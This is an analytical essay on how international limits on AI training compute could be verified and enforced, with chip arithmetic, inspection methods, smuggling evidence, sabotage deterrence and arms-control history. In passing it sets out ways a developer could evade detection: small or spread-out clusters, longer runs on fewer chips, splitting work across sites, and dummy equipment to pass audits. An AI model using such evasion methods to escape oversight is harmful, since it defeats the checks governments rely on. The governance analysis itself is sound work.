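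Weapons-grade uranium has almost no civilian uses, but the hardware that trains a frontier model can also recommend videos or forecast the weather. An inspector who finds 50,000 AI chips therefore still has to find out what they are computing. Chips also emit no radiation, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the technical methods for monitoring uranium wouldn't work on them.

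Training methods spread as text, and a new one may fit into a short paper. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it onto ordinary drives, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Control over chips can therefore stop a training run but can't bring back a model that has already leaked.

### How many chips a breach would take

At 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an Nvidia H100 does

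10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²¹ FLOP a month.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, therefore takes about 100,000 chips for a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both the 2023 and the 2025 draft treaties, takes about 1,000 chips for a month. The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of the buildings involved.

| Training run | Chips needed for a month | Power | What an outsider could see |
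|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that are unusual for so small a building |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can usually find the sites in the top two rows. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least 1 MW, so a site with 1,000 chips would have many others to blend in with.

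A strict limit is harder to police than a loose one. Enforcement also gets harder over time, because better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. A developer evading the limit can use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year takes only about 8,300 chips, a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each ran at the speed of an H100, a million chips working together could do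 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to small companies with ordinary businesses, so a million is an upper bound on the number a cheat could have hidden.

### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would record every AI chip at the factory and track it through packaging, sale and installation. No international register exists, so researchers have to reconstruct ownership from company documents and customs records. A register of new chips would miss the millions already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding those chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits become stricter.

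A location check would show whether a registered chip was still where its owner said. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. The owner could also disconnect the chip, but if thousands stopped responding at once, inspectors would have reason to visit.

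Chip tracking is close to use, at least for exports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of showing that exported AI chips have not been diverted, such as location signals, inspections or statements from the companies that hold them. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them.

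In mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence legislation. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Even a stricter version would cover only American exports. To verify a treaty, other countries would need the same information about chips inside the United States.

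### Inspections of data centres

Smugglers have already got past some commercial inspections. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to China. They allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counts boxes by appointment can miss such deception, so treaty inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and check that the servers contained working chips.

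*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several additional checks. Cameras, which most data centres already have, could show whether anyone removed or tampered with chips. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also ask suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment where they delivered it.

No international body has the right to inspect AI facilities. Many of the more sophisticated ways to verify an agreement aren't technically possible yet, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace them. Governments could then start verifying an agreement sooner, but they would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

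### Checks on what chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training and ordinary use tend to produce different patterns of power consumption and network traffic, which instruments outside the chips can measure. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, as it would for a customer.

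A stronger check is to repeat part of the work. During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records the data and code it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats them on trusted chips and checks whether the results match the saved parameters. If a fraction f of the intervals are false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

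1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of a developer's declarations about its computing work are false, an inspector who repeats 50 randomly chosen pieces of that work has a 92% chance of catching the developer. This tests only declared work, so the inspector also has to account for the rest of each chip's time.

Reliable versions of these checks are still at the research stage, as are controls inside the chip that would report or block forbidden work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that remote checks could fail if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, because an owner could decline to install the necessary software. It proposes starting with ongoing physical access for inspectors and requiring any chips they couldn't check to stay switched off.

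### Evaluators, intelligence and whistleblowers

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that monitoring its chips would miss, such as a new training method or plans for the next model. Anthropic's embedded evaluators began work in November 2026, but this method is used only where a company invites it. Extending it across borders would be difficult, since a Chinese evaluator in an American laboratory would learn secrets that are very valuable to Chinese developers. An evaluator at a declared laboratory might also never hear of a secret project elsewhere.

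Forbidden research is harder to observe than forbidden training because it needs fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to look for it, both in secret projects and in organisations that have declared their work. It ranks these methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The 2025 draft treaty would have officials interview researchers. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if many of them suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing.

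Intelligence agencies don't need permission from the country they are watching, and they could use satellites, intercepted messages and informants today. Whistleblowers can reveal a project even if it has no visible building. If each of 200 people on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Automated research could therefore make a project much easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. A government could also make leaks less likely by severely punishing anyone who spoke.

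Verification can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In the two-developer game with a 2% risk of catastrophe, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery passed about 37%. A single detection method with a 25% chance of success would fall short, but three such methods, if independent, would together have a 58% chance. Real methods aren't fully independent, since keeping a secret project small makes both satellites and whistleblowers less likely to reveal it.

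### Smuggling and American export controls

Chip smuggling offers the best evidence of how well governments track AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations. The rest is an estimate of smuggling that went undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a central guess of 25%, so its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and their sales, gave a similar total.

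The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024 and supplied roughly 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Trade statistics also point to large leaks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published that comparison in September 2026, long after a violator could have finished training a model on the first of those servers.

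Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. Chinese law allows people to sell the chips that American law forbids them to buy, and nobody searches Chinese data centres for them. If China joined an agreement, its police could look for hidden chips if it intended to comply, or help hide them if it intended to cheat.

In early 2025, the US Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule that limited chip sales worldwide, and didn't replace it until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company's data centre there. Foreign data centres that rent large amounts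 of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences or face future restrictions.

The new rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Some of China's leading AI developers belong to such companies, so much of the rule's effect will depend on how officials apply the exemption.

Licensed sales to China itself have also stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips there with US approval in the third quarter of 2026, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that the company was no longer shipping them.

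### Training across many sites

Inspectors look for large data centres because developers have usually trained a frontier model in one place, where the chips can exchange results quickly. Newer methods need less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their copies.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a developer could use many small sites to exceed the compute limits in current laws and proposed treaties, though at extra cost. The largest published run of this kind used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the calculation for larger runs extrapolates well beyond what anyone has shown to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that if distributed training methods keep improving, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also cites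 a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute is unrealistic because it would mean controlling distributed computing in general.

That objection is strongest against plans that rely on satellites and electricity records. Spreading out the work makes training less efficient, so a cheat needs more chips in total, and a complete register would be more likely to reveal that some were missing. Rahman would combine a register with surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that export controls would still matter, although scattered training would be harder to detect and shut down. They add that decentralised development could reduce harmful concentrations of power, so a measure that prevented it would also remove one way of keeping capability out of a single actor's hands.

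### China's own chips

Foreign governments can't put the chips China makes for itself on a register without Beijing's consent, but there are few of these chips for now. Huawei's output of AI computing power is already tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that it could be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

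Even a small share of the world's compute can be enough to break a limit. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the country had about two million by the end of 2025. A twentieth of those could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Export controls can keep China from matching American developers, but they can't hold it below a fixed limit without inspections inside the country.

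### Sanctions and cutting off supply

Finding evidence of a breach doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four American agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips to China, on a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Agreeing on a response may take much longer when several governments are involved and the suspected violator is a major power.

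Under the 2025 draft treaty, members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Sanctions work slowly, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage might accept several years of lost trade.

Cutting off chips would limit what a violator could build later, but it would hardly affect a training run already under way. While Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time, according to figures Rahman cites. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have roughly 1,500 failures in a month. Even if every failure permanently disabled a chip and no replacements arrived, more than 98% of the chips would still be working at the end of the month.

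### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage a country close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, and that fear of this should deter every country from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A rival would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. If those failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

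MAIM is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust. Governments have also sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that either condition holds. Hendrycks has suggested that rivals should act once thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research, and he expects such a project to take months and be visible. MIRI replies that automated research looks much like ordinary automated programming and grows gradually out of it, so there may be no clear moment to respond. Better inspections would help, but a state that threatens an attack to obtain them must first detect the activity it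 is threatening to punish.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is breaking the limit, and a spy agency recognises 90% of the guilty projects but also accuses 5% of the innocent ones. Only 27% of its accusations would then be correct. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, which Washington might mistake for a race to superintelligence and attack. An agency could also miss a real breach. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built with far fewer resources than they expected. The spying that MAIM depends on could also look like an attempt to steal the technology.

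Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and it is hard to disable enough hardware at once. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A 12-month training run that lost 11% of its chips would take about 13.5 months. If the target expects world dominance at the end, that delay won't deter it, so the attacker has to threaten something worse. MIRI thinks this would turn a fairly limited form of deterrence into one that could lead to a general war.

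Political scientists at RAND call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the aggression, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. It also predicts that international norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. The self-defence argument may justify sabotaging a real bid for dominance, but it doesn't help a government determine whether a rival is making one.

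*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence could slow development and give safety researchers more time. It argues that the effect would probably be temporary, because chips and methods would keep improving, and that the eventual confrontation could become nuclear. MIRI would forbid a much earlier step, making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. Rivals could then see a breach sooner and have more time to respond without attacking, but everyone would give up more of AI's benefits.

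### How early a breach must be noticed

Suppose a cheat uses N chips for a run of C FLOP. The other parties can stop the run only if the time they take to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out is less than

C / (10²¹ × N) months.

If detecting and stopping a breach takes six months, a cheat can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 17,000 chips. If it takes one month, the cheat needs 100,000, and if it takes a week, more than 400,000. A faster response therefore forces the cheat to build something larger and easier to see. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, a six-month delay lets a cheat succeed with only about 170 chips, which satellites are unlikely to find.

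If a country breaking the agreement has to build a new data centre, the other parties can gain time by watching for construction and large orders of equipment, but they get almost no warning if it uses an existing one. A country that expelled its inspectors and switched 100,000 working chips from serving customers to training could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, before sanctions had much effect. The threat of sanctions can still deter such a country, but stopping the run would take a response that was ready when the inspectors left.

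One option under study is a chip that stops working unless its digital licence is regularly renewed. If a country broke the agreement, the others could stop renewing the licences, and its chips would shut down without an attack. The country would have to accept such chips in advance, knowing that whoever controlled the licences could disable its AI industry in some other dispute.

Once training is over, destroying the data centre may not destroy the model, because its owner could have copied the parameters elsewhere. There may still be time to act if the model needs months of reinforcement learning or a great many chips to do serious harm. But if the model can already improve itself or help its owner attack, the other parties would have had to act before training finished.

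## What arms-control treaties show about limits and cheating

Arms-control treaties have used both kinds of restriction. Some limited a weapon, by capping the size of warships or nuclear tests or by banning the weapon altogether. Others limited who could have it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI systems now help design their successors and none of these weapons could. But the treaties are still the best record of what governments do after promising a rival that they will hold back.

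| Agreement | Limit | Check | Breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | On the weapon: size of large warships and total tonnage of each fleet | Each navy's own reports | Some cruisers were over the limit | Battleship limits lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | On the holder: an international authority would own all dangerous nuclear plants | The authority's staff and inspectors | None, as it never took effect | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
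| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | On the holder: five states keep nuclear weapons and other members forgo them | Inspectors audit nuclear material | Iraq and North Korea cheated; India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out | Nine nuclear-armed states by 2020 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On the weapon: a total ban | None | A vast secret Soviet programme | Defectors exposed it after about 16 years |
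| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | On the weapon: no underground test above 150 kilotons | Seismometers, later measurements on site | American accusations that later evidence didn't support | In force from 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | On the weapon: no ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors at bases and factories until 2001 | A Russian cruise missile, according to Washington | 2,692 missiles destroyed; the treaty ended in 2019 |

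### Battleships, cruisers and Japan's exit

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a battleship race that was straining their budgets. New battleships could weigh no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns of no more than 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It therefore limited both the ships and how the five navies ranked against each other. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the conference, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage if pressed.

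The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and relied on each government to tell the others how large its ships were. That was good enough for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The treaty was weaker on cruisers because it limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number. Navies moved their money into cruisers and built them to the maximum allowed size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this race, and a second treaty capped cruisers only in 1930.

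Navies also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The limit had pushed navies towards carriers, which later made battleships obsolete. A cap on pretraining could similarly push AI developers into reinforcement learning, with unforeseen results.

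The cheating was minor compared with Japan's departure from the treaty. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons too heavy, but that was only about a tenth over the limit, too little to decide a war. Japan's naval leaders resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

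The Japanese battleship *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, so Japan's rivals had plenty of time to enlarge their fleets. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would require 12 months' notice, but a country that already had enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within a month of leaving.

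### A ceiling that took 16 years to measure

The closest precedent for a capability ceiling is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the United States didn't ratify the treaty until 1990, largely because officials doubted that they could verify compliance.

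A distant seismometer records the magnitude m of the shock, and seismologists work back to the yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

The constants depend on the rock. A standard estimate for the American test site in Nevada is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, where the rock absorbs less of the shock, it is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would register about 6.08. Anyone who put that number into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at three times the limit.

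American officials corrected for the difference but argued for years about the size of the correction. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That year, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable buried near the bomb. Scientists calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The two governments then agreed to allow such measurements for tests above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

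Like the seismic data, AI companies' pretraining losses can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own scale. Two governments that relied on them could accuse each other of cheating in good faith while both complied. The nuclear dispute eased once both sides had measured the same explosions. AI evaluators from rival countries could likewise begin by testing the same model and comparing their results.

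The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. This added little risk, because a 160-kiloton bomb is hardly more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one. An AI limit could include the same allowance only if it were set well below the level at which models become dangerous.

### International ownership of nuclear plants

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, American officials and scientists considered how to prevent a race for them. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium plants could always turn quickly to making a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. It proposed that an international authority own every dangerous plant and mine, so that a government would break the rules just by having one of its own. It also proposed spreading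 the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have some.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment for a breach. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy its nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards.

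Each sequence left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check that others weren't arming. The Soviet Union also expected Western governments to outvote it in the new authority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and it went no further.

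Stalin might have rejected the Baruch Plan even on better terms. He had ordered a full-scale bomb project in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied designs from the American project. He had little reason to accept a system that would stop him from catching up.

A plan for joint custody of AI must also settle who gives up what first. Forethought's design postpones the hardest part of that negotiation by leaving China out of the founding group. But the design then depends on China agreeing to join later on terms others have written, or on the project staying ahead if China refuses.

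### A few permitted holders

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

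The International Atomic Energy Agency audits these other members' uranium and plutonium, using inspections, seals and cameras. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, and aim to discover within a month if that much separated plutonium has gone missing. Nobody can yet say how much compute is dangerous in the same sense, and the amount would fall each year as methods improved.

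President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2020, 50 years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, nine did. Some of the difference has causes other than the treaty, since many countries never wanted the bomb and others relied on American protection. Still, South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

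India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. In 2008, the United States agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology anyway. India got much of what members receive for giving up the bomb while keeping its weapons. If an AI agreement rewarded members with chips or access to models, those providing the rewards would face the same temptation to make an exception for a useful outsider.

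Iraq violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while passing inspections at the sites it had declared. It was working on enriching uranium at other sites, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, but no member has to accept it.

Inspectors caught North Korea early. In 1992, their samples showed that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years to act, but neither aid nor the threat of sanctions was enough to stop it. They might have only a few months to respond to a breach of an AI limit.

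### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and helped to administer it as one of three depositaries, but greatly enlarged its own offensive programme.

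Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that presented itself as a civilian drug business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. By his account, it could produce hundreds of tons of anthrax a year in wartime and kept a stockpile of smallpox.

Outsiders had a strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The first senior insider to reveal the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

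This history is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers. If 60,000 people had worked on the programme for all 16 years, Pasechnik's defection would amount to about one disclosure per million years of work. The calculation in the previous section assumed that each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a rate about 10,000 times as high. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the staff was smaller for much of the period and many employees didn't know what their work was for. But a government that controls travel and punishes dissent can clearly keep a very large project secret.

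The Soviet Union gained little from cheating. It already had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and weapons it kept secret could not deter anyone. A secret AI model could be more useful than secret anthrax, because its owner could immediately use it for research, hacking or weapons design without revealing that it existed. If a government cheated on this scale for so little, a promise to forgo superintelligence would be even less reliable without inspections.

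Fear of the United States also played a part. Alibek wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he joined a delegation in December 1991 that toured American sites and saw no sign of a weapons programme. Besides catching Soviet cheating, inspections might therefore have removed one of the reasons for it, as reassurance does in a stag hunt.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

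The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 had the most intrusive inspections of the six. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched crews destroy them and made further visits at short notice.

For 13 years, each country could also keep a team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors X-rayed canisters leaving the factory, which let them identify the missile inside without seeing its full design. Inspectors of AI development have a comparable problem, because they must distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of the same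 chips.

The total ban made the inspectors' work easier. They didn't have to work out whether a country had 90 missiles or 110, because having even one was a breach. A ban on all training above some amount of compute would have part of this advantage over a rule that required judging each model's safety, although inspectors would still have to measure the compute.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Russia denies that the missile could fly far enough to break the rules. By the American account, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It also tested the missile at short range from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but the United States concluded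 from the two together that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI developer could similarly divide its work into training runs that each stayed under a limit.

### Why governments resist inspection

Most arms races never produce a treaty, even though weapons are expensive and rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer of them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because the inspections needed to show that each side is complying can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

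Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq shows why a government might fear inspectors even if it had little left to hide. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

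A simple version of the theory takes t as the amount of access that inspectors get. Let d(t) be the chance that they catch a cheat, d* the chance needed to deter one, s(t) the harm from exposed secrets, and B the benefit of the agreement. The two sides can reach an agreement only if some level of access satisfies both

d(t) ≥ d* and s(t) ≤ B.

In the two-developer game with a 2% risk of catastrophe, each side is 3.1 better off under joint restraint than in a joint race, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes about 37%. Suppose that inspectors with 37% of full access would have a 37% chance of catching a cheat. Suppose also that full access would expose secrets and leave each side with a net loss of 10, even after counting what it learned about the other. The access needed to deter cheating would then mean a loss of about 3.7 for each side, more than the agreement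 is worth, so they would race. If better tools gave inspectors the same chance of catching a cheat with a third of the exposure, the loss would fall to about 1.2 and both sides would gain by signing.

The theory fits several of the treaties. INF inspectors mostly looked at missiles that were about to be destroyed, whose secrets had little future value. The cable at the nuclear test sites measured the size of an explosion but revealed much less about the bomb's design. For biological weapons, nobody found a method that both sides could accept. Ryan recalls that negotiators spent a decade on an inspection protocol for the 1972 convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials objected that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

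Arms control has also failed for reasons other than secrecy. Japan left a naval treaty, which had no inspections, because it disliked the rank the treaty gave it, and the Baruch Plan stalled partly over who would disarm first.

### What AI inspectors would expose

A register of every large data centre would help inspectors find hidden training runs, but it would also give a government considering sabotage a list of targets. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of sabotage, so it could make states less willing to declare their sites. An inspector who saw a laboratory's code could also learn a training method worth months of research. Soviet inspectors couldn't have rebuilt an American missile after visiting its base, but a competent AI researcher might be able to reproduce a training method just by remembering the idea behind it.

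The measures that track capability best also tend to expose the most confidential information. Counting the chips in a building reveals little about how a company trains its models. Repeating part of a training run can expose data and code, and testing an unreleased model at full strength shows a rival how far ahead its owner is. Governments may therefore have to choose between a crude limit they would let others inspect and a precise one they wouldn't. Strict limits make this choice harder because inspectors have to enter many more buildings.

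Software may ease this conflict. A sealed device could check the records of a training run and report only whether the run stayed within the limit, much as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk distinguished one missile from another. Both governments would have to trust the device, and such tools are still experimental.

Exposure may also do less harm than governments assume. Satellites already reveal the largest data centres, and Chinese developers learn a great deal by distilling American models. Showing inspectors a secret matters less if rivals will discover it within a few months anyway. The leading country would still have more to lose than its rivals, so the United States might ask for concessions on other issues in return for opening its laboratories.

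### Whether training is harder to control than missiles

Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, that AI would be a much harder arms-control problem than earlier technologies. It reasoned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead (quoted in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). It added that regimes such as the INF Treaty took decades to build. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who also thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

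Silos are unusually easy to verify, however. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count them. It didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't see, and both countries put more of them on each missile. Later negotiators had to find ways to verify limits on mobile missiles and to monitor factories that made both permitted and forbidden types. A data centre that can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month is closer to a silo than to a Soviet anthrax laboratory in how hard it is to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is far easier to hide, and Anthropic's comparison is right for a limit that strict.

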